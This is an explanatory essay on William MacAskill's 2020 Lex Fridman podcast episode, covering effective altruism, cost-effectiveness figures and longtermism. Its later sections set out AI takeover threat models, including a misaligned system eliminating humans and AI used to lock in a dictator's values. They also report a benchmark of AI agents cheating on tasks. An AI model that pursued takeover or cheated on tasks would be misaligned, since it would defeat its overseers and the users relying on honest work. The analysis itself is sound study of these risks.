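# William MacAskill on the Lex Fridman Podcast, episode 84 (2020)

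## The episode and its case for effective altruism

"William MacAskill: Effective Altruism" is episode 84 of the AI researcher Lex Fridman's podcast and runs for 1 hour, 31 minutes and 9 seconds. MacAskill is a moral philosopher at Oxford and one of the founders of effective altruism, the project of finding out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and then doing it. The name also covers the community that grew up around the project. Fridman recorded the conversation before the coronavirus pandemic and released it at the end of March 2020. *William MacAskill* (2020) is listed under 28 March in a copy of the show's feed and under 29 March in an online library of the episodes.

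The show was then called the Artificial Intelligence Podcast, and *Lexicap*, an index of machine-made transcripts, lists the previous episode as one with the philosopher Nick Bostrom on superintelligence. MacAskill's episode spends much less time on AI. In the podcast's published outline, the part on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, starts at 1:19:08 and takes up 12 of the 91 minutes, including closing remarks. Effective altruism and the criticism of it fill 33 minutes, and poverty, suffering and animal welfare another 20. The rest covers other threats to humanity's survival and an opening discussion of utopia, social media and advertising.

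An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism is the view that it matters most. Neither MacAskill nor Fridman uses the word "longtermism" in the conversation, though Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, had discussed the case for the strong version with MacAskill two months earlier.

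### How the movement began

In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *William MacAskill*, MacAskill says effective altruism came out of two separate groups. (The transcript was made by speech-recognition software and contains errors.) The first group was MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord, at Oxford. Both had read Peter Singer, who argues that anyone walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to run in and save the child, even if it ruins a suit worth a few thousand dollars. A similar amount, given to the right charity, can also save a child's life in a poor country. Singer concludes that people in rich countries have the same kind of obligation to give, and to go on giving until most of their income has gone. Those who resist the conclusion usually look for a moral difference between the two cases, such as distance or the number of other people who could help.

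In 2009 Ord and MacAskill set up Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Ord pledged everything he earned above £20,000 a year. The group started with 23 members, and by the time MacAskill spoke to Fridman it had more than 4,000, who had pledged a total of $1.5 billion. MacAskill was then giving away about 20% of his own income.

The second group began in about 2007 with Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked at a hedge fund and wanted to know where to donate. They looked for something like product reviews, found nothing that satisfied them, and founded GiveWell, originally based in New York, to do the research. Older evaluators such as Charity Navigator mostly examined a charity's finances and transparency, which helps donors avoid the worst organisations but not find the best. GiveWell tried to estimate how much good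 a donation would do. It has since become a large funder. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* lists $616 million raised and $427 million directed to programmes in the year to January 2026.

MacAskill explains the shared idea to Fridman by comparing charitable giving to investing. If a stranger in the street asked you to invest in a wonderful company, you would suspect a scam. People give money to charity collectors on no better evidence, although more is at stake.

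### The hundredfold argument

MacAskill judges an action by how many people it benefits and by how much. In the first hour of the Lex Fridman Podcast conversation, he applies this standard to money and claims that a middle-class person in a rich country can do about a hundred times as much for the world's poorest people as for people at their own level of income.

The claim follows from a standard assumption in economics, that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. Write *W* for wellbeing, *y* for income and *k* for a constant that is the same for everyone:

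*W* = *k* ln(*y*)

The value of one extra dollar is the slope of this curve, which is *k*/*y*. Someone with a hundredth of your income therefore gains a hundred times as much from that dollar as you do. MacAskill puts it in terms of doubling. Going from $1,000 a year to $2,000 adds *k* ln 2 to a person's wellbeing, and so does going from $100,000 to $200,000, which costs a hundred times as much.

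The factor of 100 holds only for small gifts, because each extra dollar adds less to the poor person's wellbeing as their income rises. A gift of $1,000 adds 0.69*k* to the wellbeing of someone on $1,000 a year and about 0.01*k* to that of someone on $100,000, a ratio of roughly 70. The shape of the curve affects the ratio more than the size of the gift does. MacAskill calls the logarithm a conservative choice, since many economists favour something steeper. If the value of a dollar falls with income to the power of 1.5 instead of 1, the ratio for small gifts rises from 100 to 1,000. If the power is 0.5, it drops to 10.

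The case also assumes that middle-class people in rich countries are a hundred times richer than the global poor. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, from November 2026, puts the consumption of the average person in extreme poverty at $1.95 a day and that of the average person worldwide at $22. A hundred times $1.95 is $195 a day, or about $71,000 a year for each member of a household. Many professionals without children live on that much, but a family of four on a typical income does not, and for someone who lives on $30,000 a year the multiple is about 42. These figures already adjust for differences in prices, however, and a dollar sent to a poor country usually buys more there than at home, which raises the multiple. "A hundred" is best read as the right order of magnitude for a well-off donor.

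The argument also has a moral premise, that equal gains in wellbeing count equally whoever receives them. A donor who thinks that family or compatriots have a stronger claim can accept all the arithmetic and still give less. The argument also requires that the money reach the people it is meant to help. MacAskill's example is GiveDirectly, a charity that gives about $1,000 to a poor family and that GiveWell treated as the baseline for everything else. GiveWell estimates that the best health programmes do much better. Its *Against Malaria Foundation*, an account of a December 2024 grant, puts bed nets at 9 to 19 times the cost-effectiveness of unconditional cash. The hundredfold multiple, which the episode's closing quotation likens to "a 99% off sale", is therefore the starting point of the case for giving abroad.

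### Three tests for choosing a cause

A cause, in the movement's vocabulary, is a broad problem to which people can give effort, such as global poverty or factory farming. MacAskill names three tests for choosing between causes: scale (how big the problem is), tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and neglectedness (how little others are doing). He does not tell Fridman how to combine them, but effective altruists often treat them as a product:

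good per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (percentage solved per 1% more resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

The intermediate units cancel. The last term accounts for neglectedness. A million dollars adds 10% to a field with annual spending of $10 million, but 0.01% to one with annual spending of $10 billion. A huge problem can therefore be a poor choice for the next donor if others already fund it well or if nobody knows what would help.

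MacAskill works through two examples, insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria and campaigns to get hens out of cages. Several of his numbers are now out of date. The table compares them with more recent figures from the World Bank's *Poverty*, GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* and Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which compiles data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

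| | MacAskill in 2020 | Later figure | Source of later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in extreme poverty | 700 million, on under $2 a day | 811 million in 2026, on under $3 a day | World Bank |
| Cost of one bed net | $5 | About $6 | GiveWell |
| Cost per life saved with nets | About $3,000 | About $5,500 (2022–2024 average) | GiveWell |
| GiveWell's top charities | 7 | 4 | GiveWell |
| Land animals slaughtered each year | About 50 billion | 87.9 billion in 2024 | Faunalytics, from FAO data |

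The poverty figures use different poverty lines, so they don't show that poverty rose. The official line was $1.90 a day when MacAskill spoke, according to Kraus in *Poverty's meteoric rise*. In June 2025 the World Bank raised the line from $2.15 to $3. According to Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025), that change alone added 125 million people to the count without making anyone poorer.

### Bed nets

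On scale, malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, and about 70% of them are African children under five, according to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, published in August 2026. (DRC is the Democratic Republic of the Congo.)

Nets stand out for their tractability, although saving a life in 2020 probably cost more than $3,000. MacAskill's figure is closer to an older estimate of about $3,340, which Weller reported in *The world's best charity can save a life for $3,337.06*. GiveWell estimated $4,500 per life saved for a 2020 grant in Guinea. The $7.2 million grant was to pay for 1.6 million nets and save about 1,700 lives, or one life for roughly every 940 nets. Saving a life costs far more than a net because most children who sleep under a net would have survived without one, and the cost includes their nets too.

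The evidence that nets work is strong by the standards of charity. GiveWell estimates, based on a systematic review of trials, that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the place. Its researchers also tested the effect of nets in the DRC, where campaigns reach different provinces at different times. They compared nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had new nets, and found fewer infections and child deaths on that side. GiveWell has hired an independent researcher to replicate the analysis and is still reviewing the results.

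The same data count against MacAskill's remark that a net protects two children for two years. Just after a campaign in the DRC, more than 80% of infants slept under a net. That share fell to around 50% after two years and about 20% after three.

Neglectedness is harder to judge, because effective altruists' own funding has changed how neglected the cause is. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant ever, $276 million for mosquito nets in the DRC. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the grant will avert 67,000 deaths, or one for about every $4,100. GiveWell thought that without the grant, 16 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no mass net campaign between 2027 and 2029, partly because the Global Fund, the main international funder, caps the share of its malaria money that any one country can receive. Even so, about half of the 92 million nets would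 have been supplied anyway. GiveWell also worries that other funders may pull back now that it is covering about two thirds of the cost.

Most of the money, $212 million, came from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker that raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion and called the increase a one-off surge. Nets may still be neglected, since the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys them, was about $200 million short for 2026 distributions, according to Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight*. A post on an effective altruism forum, *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, makes the more useful point that a charity is almost never "full". Each large grant uses up the best opportunities, so a donor should ask how much worse the remaining ones are. The DRC grant's estimated cost-effectiveness was about 16 times GiveWell's benchmark,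 and GiveWell's bar for funding was 6 times, so later grants could be a good deal less cost-effective and still qualify.

### Hens in cages

MacAskill begins his case on factory farming with the number of animals involved, tens of billions a year. He says most are in factory farms, where workers cut off beaks and tails without anaesthetic to save a few pence on meat or eggs. His figure of 50 billion was probably too low even in 2020. The FAO total grew by 1.85% in 2024, and at that rate it would have been above 80 billion in 2020. But most of those animals are chickens raised for meat, and the campaigns he recommends are about laying hens, so neither total measures the problem that a cage-free pledge addresses.

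In cage-free campaigns, nonprofits press supermarket and restaurant chains to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, so the farms that supply them have to change. MacAskill said on the podcast that the top 50 food retailers and fast food companies had all made such pledges, and that each dollar given to the nonprofits spared hundreds of chickens from cages. He was also open to regulation, but thought the farm industry had too much influence over US regulators, except in the case of a few successful ballot initiatives. He gave no spending figures to show how neglected the cause was.

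"Hundreds of chickens per dollar" calls for more caution than the cost of a net. A pledge helps no hens until the company keeps it, some companies would have switched anyway, and a hen outside a cage may still live in a crowded shed. If the figure is right, and we take it as 200, the $3,000 that saved one child in MacAskill's other example would spare 600,000 hens from cages. Which is better depends on how much a hen's suffering counts, and the three tests cannot settle that. MacAskill guessed that a chicken, whose brain is about a three-hundredth the size of a human's, is less conscious than a person, but not three hundred times less. He did not say how many hens would count as much as one child. Someone who shares his guess will find it hard to put nets first on these numbers, though anyone who gives animals no weight would have no reason to fund work on cages.

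### Objections from Rand, from capitalism and from the left

Fridman drew the first objection from Ayn Rand, the novelist who considered selfishness a virtue in her philosophy, objectivism. Some of her admirers had attacked MacAskill after an earlier interview with Joe Rogan. Fridman wondered whether objectivism and effective altruism might be compatible, since a person who chooses to do good should want to be good at it. MacAskill thought they were fundamentally opposed. If Rand means that people ought to benefit themselves whatever the consequences for others, that contradicts effective altruism. If she means that selfishness is the best way to make society flourish, that is an empirical claim, and he found it a suspicious coincidence that helping himself would also be the best way to help the world.

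MacAskill's second answer is good. His first will not persuade a convinced egoist, and he hardly tries to persuade one. When asked earlier why anyone should do good, he said that there is someone whose life you can save, and that there is no deeper reason. He did admit to liking Rand's ideal of thinking for yourself and not taking your priorities from society, and said that effective altruism satisfied the same urge in him.

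Fridman then suggested, more mildly, that since he loves robots, perhaps he should just build them as well as he can and let the benefits spread. MacAskill agreed that talent matters, saying he would be a terrible artist, and that people should choose work they can excel at from among the options likely to do a lot of good. But he argued that pursuing one's strengths without looking at the world's problems would be best only in a society that had corrected every market failure. In our society, animals and future people don't take part in markets, and the very poor have almost no purchasing power.

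The capitalist side has better evidence than Fridman offered. Extreme poverty fell from around 2.3 billion people in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, and the World Bank attributes the fall largely to economic growth in East and South Asia. No charity has done anything comparable. But the people who are still poor have largely missed out on that growth. Average consumption worldwide has risen by about 70% since 1990, while among those in extreme poverty, by the World Bank's figures, it has risen by 10% and has fallen over the past decade. That is close to what one would expect from MacAskill's point about purchasing power, and it is a reason to direct help to the people growth has missed, even though growth has helped many others.

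MacAskill said that critics on the left fault effective altruists for doing too little to dismantle capitalism, which these critics see as the root of most of the problems he cares about. He rejected that diagnosis because he doubted that the alternatives would treat animals, the global poor or future generations much better. He also rejected the tactics, arguing that particular reforms can do enormous good, while replacing the entire system is "perhaps a million times harder".

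The million is rhetorical, but the reply doesn't answer a narrower complaint, that a movement that favours measurable results may neglect institutions, where results are hard to measure. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, counts 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10% by 2050, and all but ten of them suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption. Bed nets save children in such countries but don't address the causes of the countries' poverty. MacAskill did tell Fridman that some causes require argument where data are lacking, and GiveWell now makes some grants for policy change. His best evidence on tactics is probably the cage-free campaigns for hens, which set out to change how a whole industry treats its animals while leaving the economic system in place.

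## Future generations and the two dangers from AI

Fridman introduced existential risk as effective altruism's third priority, after poverty and animal welfare. MacAskill said that thinking about future generations made him concerned about it. He holds that future people matter morally and that there may be vast numbers of them. Humanity could last a million years if it survives as long as a typical mammal species, a billion if it survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and trillions if it settles other stars. Some events could take that future away, by causing extinction or by trapping humanity in a very bad state.

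MacAskill did not rank the three priorities numerically, and he admitted that nobody can measure progress on existential risk with any precision. But his closing answer suggests where his priorities lie. When Fridman asked which one problem he would remove from the world, he chose people's lack of concern for whether the long-run future goes well.

That lack of concern had surprised him. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris published in January 2020, he said he had been trying out the argument on lecture audiences, and that probably the most common objection was that future people don't matter, or that there is no reason to care about them. He said moral philosophers take it for granted that when someone is born makes no moral difference.

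A subtler way to resist is to accept that a person harmed in the year 2500 counts as much as a person harmed today, but deny that it is a loss if that person is never born. Extinction leaves no future people to harm, so to count their absence as a loss, you have to believe that adding good lives makes the world better. The disagreement matters much less if people will exist anyway and the question is how well they will live. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill later distinguished efforts that improve humanity's chance of survival from efforts that improve its flourishing if it does survive.

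### A worked comparison with bed nets

An illustration shows how much depends on future people. Suppose that $1 billion lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the expected gain is

8,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 80,000 lives

at $12,500 each. That is about four times the $3,000 MacAskill quoted for saving a life with bed nets. If 100 trillion future people count as well, the expected gain is about a billion lives, at $1 each.

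In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosopher Hilary Greaves and MacAskill reach the same assumed cut in risk for work on AI, 0.001 percentage points per $1 billion. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and that well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Both figures are judgements, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists. For bed nets they use $4,000 per life, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table gives their estimates for three kinds of work on existential risk, also in lives per $100.

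| | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10²⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Reducing risk from AI | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The smallest number, 10¹⁴ or 100 trillion, assumes ten billion people a century for a million years. Greaves and MacAskill prefer 10²⁴, which depends on assigning a small chance to settling space or creating conscious AI. Anyone who sets those possibilities aside is left with the more cautious first column, where the case depends on the AI work, the only row that beats bed nets and the one with the least evidence behind it. Pandemic work comes close, and asteroid detection falls short by a factor of about 800.

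The figure for people now alive is just as fragile. If the chance of AI killing everyone were 5% instead of 0.1%, and the money still prevented 1% of such cases, the cost per life would fall from $12,500 to $250. Donors could then prefer AI work to bed nets without counting future people. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* makes a similar calculation for nuclear war, assuming a 40% chance of war within a century, 5 billion deaths, and $25 billion to remove 1% of the risk. That comes to $1,250 per life. The $25 billion is an estimate for pandemics, used because there was no better figure for nuclear war, but the result suggests that donors who care only about the living could still have reason to fund work on disasters that kill billions.

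### Thorstad's objection

A price of $1 per life rests on the assumption that humanity will have a long future if it survives the present danger. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works out what follows if the danger returns every century.

Suppose that each century of human existence is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

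*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, but almost a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose we remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which covers this century and everything that may follow. The gain is therefore

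*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Removing this century's risk entirely would gain just one century's worth of value, however long the future might be, because later dangers would remain.

The worked example assumes 10 billion lives per century. If the risk is a constant 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by 0.001 percentage points gains 500,000 lives, at $2,000 each. That is still cheaper than saving lives with bed nets, but the difference is too small to be conclusive, given how rough the inputs are. If the risk is a constant 0.1%, the cost is about $10 per life. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest against people who think humanity is in great danger, who are often the ones who most want to work on existential risk.

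Their best reply is that the danger will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to manage that power. If we survive it, risk may fall to a low level. In Thorstad's model, if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains about 16 centuries' worth of value, compared with a tenth of a century's worth if the risk never falls. If the perilous period lasts 20 centuries, the gain shrinks to about 0.4 of a century's worth, because humanity would probably die out before the period ended, whatever we did now.

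Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far, because new technology created the danger and more is coming. People who expect humanity to grow wiser seldom explain how that would happen. Some economists' models imply that richer societies will buy more safety, but the leading one assumes that they spend optimally, while in practice each country would prefer that others pay. These objections are fair, but Thorstad sets aside, as too large for the paper, the argument that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage its risks. That could lower risk enough for the arithmetic to work, but it would also create the kind of power that MacAskill warned Fridman about.

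### How hard it is to kill everyone

MacAskill thinks it would be very hard to kill every human. An all-out nuclear war followed by nuclear winter might kill billions, but some people live in places like coastal New Zealand, where the climate would stay more stable, and others would be on submarines. People would also go to enormous lengths to survive.

MacAskill expected survivors to rebuild. Humans took up agriculture around 10,000 BC and built cities around 3000 BC, and the Industrial Revolution came only a few thousand years later. A typical mammal species lasts half a million to a million years, so survivors would have plenty of time to do it again. But he allowed that a population of under a thousand might lack the genetic diversity to recover, and that diseases such as HIV, which medicine and sanitation now hold back, could be a much heavier burden on a ruined society.

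Nuclear weapons are also easier to contain than some later technologies may be. MacAskill attributed the absence of nuclear war since 1945 partly to luck. He said President Kennedy had estimated the odds of a nuclear exchange during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. MacAskill also credited mutually assured destruction, under which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Fridman added that the weapons are hard to build, and MacAskill agreed that this was important, along with governments' ability to control the material needed to make them.

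Engineered viruses might lack both safeguards. MacAskill said companies were already developing kits for printing DNA at home, which might one day let almost anyone make a deadly virus. Deterrence doesn't work on people willing to die. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult of the 1990s that expected Armageddon and, in his account, believed it was better to die before it than during it. The cult had chemical and biological weapons programmes and, he said, enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill 4 million people.

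Aum is good evidence that some groups would use such a weapon, but not that a virus could reach everyone. The distance that would protect New Zealanders from a nuclear winter would also give them some protection from a virus. Greaves and MacAskill think designers could make a virus both highly contagious and highly lethal, leaving too few survivors for the species to recover. But the risk is very uncertain, since the estimates they cite for an extinction-level pandemic in the next hundred years range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50.

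### Takeover by misaligned AI

Distance would offer less protection against an AI that can plan. MacAskill told Fridman that people often conflate the different risks from AI. He began with the classic one, which he associated with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

In this picture, developers move from narrow systems, which do one kind of task, to AGI. AGI helps build better AI, which helps build still better AI, leading to a fast takeoff, a sharp speed-up in what AI can do. One system ends up far ahead of the rest, and perhaps more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Its goals are misaligned, meaning they aren't what people intended. Humans compete with it for control and resources, so it eliminates them. MacAskill compares this to *Homo sapiens* eradicating the Neanderthals.

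The system would not have to be hostile to take over. Greaves and MacAskill point out that having more resources and facing fewer threats helps with almost any goal. Even an AI whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, Bostrom's toy example, would have a reason to take over.

MacAskill thought people should take the risk of misaligned AI taking over very seriously and not dismiss it as science fiction, but he considered other outcomes more likely and comparably bad. A takeover by misaligned AI would require one system to pull far ahead of all the others and people to lose control of it, neither of which is necessary for the outcome that worried him most.

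### Value lock-in

In the scenario MacAskill considers more likely, AI does what its owners want, and no single system takes off on its own. Many systems together still bring very rapid economic and technological progress, which concentrates power in the hands of a few people, one country or a single dictator. Those in charge then pass their values on to AI systems, which people can copy and which need not die. MacAskill imagined Donald Trump or Xi Jinping creating AI "progeny" in their own image. Every tyrant so far has died within about a century of being born, and MacAskill regards the limited human lifespan as one of the main drivers of change in history. A society run by AI would lose that source of change. He calls the result lock-in, in which one set of values controls society indefinitely and nobody can revise it.

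Greaves and MacAskill describe how a ruler might do it. An authoritarian country builds superintelligent AI well before its rivals and uses it to dominate the world. AI police prevent rebellions, and an AI army removes the threat of a coup. Before dying, the leader hands power to an AI successor. The successor's goals could be programmed directly or learned from the leader's speech and behaviour, or it could be a digital copy of the leader's brain.

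The longtermist argument covers lock-in as well as extinction because both would last. The effects of most of our actions fade or become impossible to predict. But if the world may soon settle into one of several very long-lasting states, a small change in the odds now matters for as long as that state continues. A very large number of people could also live under a locked-in regime, so someone who sees no loss in people never being born can still object to it.

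MacAskill claimed that a utopia designed by Hitler, Stalin, Trump or Xi would be far worse than the best future we could create, though not necessarily a hell on earth. Fridman replied that some people think Trump's would be the best possible future, and that this is why people need to explore the question together.

MacAskill gave Fridman little argument that lock-in is the more likely danger, and it depends on several conditions. Control over AI has to work so well that a successor stays faithful for thousands of years, rivals have to be unable to catch up, and the ruler has to want permanence. It also has to matter who is in charge. In 2022 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, the careers charity he co-founded, that some people expect anyone with a superintelligent adviser to reason their way to roughly the right values, while others think that values depend heavily on who holds power.

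He has put much more weight on that second possibility than longtermists usually do, and his main historical example is the abolition of slavery. The slave trade was booming when Britain abolished it, he said, so economics does not explain its end. The historian Anton Howes had suggested to him that without one particular campaign, which began mainly among Quakers in North America, abolition might have come decades or centuries later, or never. MacAskill found this plausible but conceded that it is very hard to know from a single case. If Howes is right, even a well-meaning ruler could do terrible harm by locking in society's values before the next such campaign could succeed.

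### The long reflection

When Fridman opened the conversation by asking what utopia would look like, MacAskill said that we don't know. He proposed a "long reflection", a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which people no longer face scarcity or urgent problems and can debate what is valuable. They would wait until afterwards to do anything as drastic as spreading to the stars. The long reflection is the opposite of lock-in because it keeps every question about values open until people have had time to think. MacAskill told Fridman that it might be better not to bother if the debate were to take place on Twitter. In an earlier description, collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, he said that humanity would first have to reduce extinction risk to almost zero. He hoped that people with very different values could all agree to aim for such a period.

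The economist Robin Hanson objects, in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), that someone would have to enforce the wait. Within a few decades, many small choices in the same direction add up to changes that society could undo only with enormous difficulty. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks it would amount to a world government. People would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever, which would make the long reflection itself a kind of lock-in.

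A milder version would let society change freely and forbid only what nobody could ever reverse. But almost anything short of extinction can be reversed with enough effort or sacrifice, so someone would still have to decide how much is too much. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could weaken people's reasoning and their capacity for moral progress, which are the reasons for waiting.

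Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* lists two things that might keep the future open without a world government: strong global coordination, and a world in which defence is easier than attack. MacAskill has moved towards a more modest idea, arguing in an interview with Wiblin (2026) that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor. This would avoid a single ruler, but the coalition would still have to deal with outsiders who raced ahead on their own.

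### Three ways to help

Fridman could see how to help with poverty and animal welfare but found AI mysterious, and he asked what individuals could do about it. MacAskill's first suggestion was a career in technical AI safety. Researchers work mostly on current machine-learning systems, and sometimes on theory, to make sure that AI can learn human values and act as people want. He said this work was most relevant to the danger of AI taking over. It does less to prevent lock-in and could even make lock-in easier, because a dictator needs AI that obeys.

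He considered policy "even more important at the moment", which fits his view of which danger is more likely. He said it should aim to spread the benefits of AI widely, keep power out of the hands of a small group, and prevent races in which AI companies cut corners on safety. He named no particular laws, but he was more specific in *How to make the future better*, from August 2025, where he wrote that military AI should come from several providers, several branches of government should oversee it, and transparency rules should help outsiders spot emerging risks.

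People already settled in another career could donate. MacAskill recommended the Long Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism had set up to choose projects on donors' behalf. He also named two research groups, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. The case for giving depended partly on how little others were spending. A year later, Greaves and MacAskill could find only one major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus, Open Philanthropy, which spent under $30 million a year on them. They were unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

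## How likely an AI catastrophe is, in 2020 and since

Near the end of the episode, Fridman asked whether AI kept MacAskill up at night. MacAskill thought people would probably solve the problems and called a good outcome "by far the most likely", but he said that even a 1% chance of losing civilisation's entire future was terrifying. He expected to disagree with Elon Musk about the odds of doom, but said it didn't really matter whether they were 1% or 50%, since people should take every possible safeguard either way.

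Seven months before the episode, MacAskill (2019) wrote in *Ask Me Anything!*, on an effective altruism forum, that he had lowered his estimate of existential risk this century from about 20% to below 1%. This change did not come up in the episode. In the same post, he put the chance of a medium or fast takeoff in the next hundred years, such as AI doubling world output within six months, at less than 10%.

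In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published in January 2020, MacAskill said he had taken the 20% figure from Toby Ord. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the total risk at about one in six, with almost two thirds of that coming from misaligned superintelligence. MacAskill's own estimate was 0.1% to 1% for all causes together, so the part from AI would be smaller still.

### Slow and narrow AI

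MacAskill reasoned that because long-range forecasting is very hard, the best guess is usually that past trends will continue. Automation had advanced for two centuries without a sudden jump, and he expected AI to continue in the same way. A system might go from poor to superhuman at one task within a few years, but progress from one task to the next, as from chess to Go, was much slower. He also expected AI systems to stay narrow, because general-purpose tools are rare and, like a Swiss army knife, usually worse at each job than specialised ones.

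A commenter who posted as nonn pointed out that a risk below 1% means more than 99% confidence that AGI either won't arrive this century or will turn out well. Another commenter, Tobias Baumann, mostly agreed with MacAskill but noted that if transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving this century, his estimate requires the chance that it then causes extinction to be below 10%. MacAskill answered that he found it very likely that AGI won't arrive this century, and also very likely that it will turn out well if it does. In nonn's view, past trends were a weak guide once the conditions for a break with them were in place. Someone who saw working engines, political stability and early capitalism should have raised the odds of an industrial revolution from a few per cent to at least 20%, and nonn thought AI was showing similar signs.

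Events have since supported nonn's view on narrowness. OpenAI now sells personal agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases for their users, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026). *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, although about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

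MacAskill's economic forecast has held up better. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, November 2026) reported that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before. At that rate, output per hour would take 33 years to double. There is no economic takeoff yet, but his forecast covers a century, so the first seven years can't show whether it is right.

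The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had argued that a takeoff was more likely than MacAskill thought. Growth sped up after the invention of farming and again with the Industrial Revolution. If the next speed-up comes after a similar gap, measured in doublings of the economy instead of years, it could well happen within a century. MacAskill replied that a change in climate may have triggered the first speed-up and a change in culture the second, and that neither depends on how many times the economy has doubled. He still put the chance of another speed-up at around 10%.

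He also cited Metaculus, a forecasting site, which gave a 0.5% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people by 2100. A commenter called Linch replied that a single short comment had moved the site's median on a climate question from 24% to 10%, so its users had probably not thought very hard about such risks. A more basic problem is that the figure leaves out a takeover or lock-in that most people survive. Freitas-Groff's *AI Reference Classes* (2023) estimated the risks from AI by comparison with past events, the kind of method MacAskill favoured, and found that AI gaining control of much of the world was considerably more likely than human extinction.

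### The bomb that kills its makers

MacAskill expected new technologies to be safe by default. He imagined the arms company BAE Systems deciding to build a new kind of bomb, with critics warning that a badly designed one would kill everyone in the company and their families. He put the chance of BAE blowing itself up well below 1%, even in a race with Lockheed Martin. Governments also have an incentive to prevent disaster. One percentage point of extinction risk means 3 million expected deaths among 300 million Americans, so even at $1 million a life, the United States should be willing to pay $3 trillion to remove it.

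His main exception was war, when countries do things plainly against their own interests. He told Wiblin and Harris that about 90% of the century's existential risk came from wartime. In the most believable story of AI takeover he could think of, China is losing a war with the United States and gives an AI control of its automated army.

Wiblin doubted that governments could be trusted even in peacetime, citing the build-up of nuclear weapons and the Soviet biological weapons programme. A commenter, Wei Dai, made the deeper objection that the bomb argument covers only harms that people are anxious to avoid, whereas a technology could slowly push civilisation towards the wrong values without killing anyone. MacAskill agreed. This is an important concession because the danger he stressed to Fridman was value lock-in. A dictator who makes his own values permanent gets what he wants, so his instinct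 for self-preservation does not protect other people.

The comparison also assumes that a company that wants a safe product can make one. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, measured how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. The rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. Customers don't want agents that cheat, so some developers either can't yet prevent cheating or release models before they have done so. Companies may tolerate cheating because it is much less dangerous than a bomb.

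There is also evidence of caution. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. MacAskill predicted this behaviour, but the delay's effect may be small. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Amodei also asked for a law that would let governments block risky training, which suggests he doesn't expect voluntary caution to be enough.

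### Bostrom's argument and deep learning

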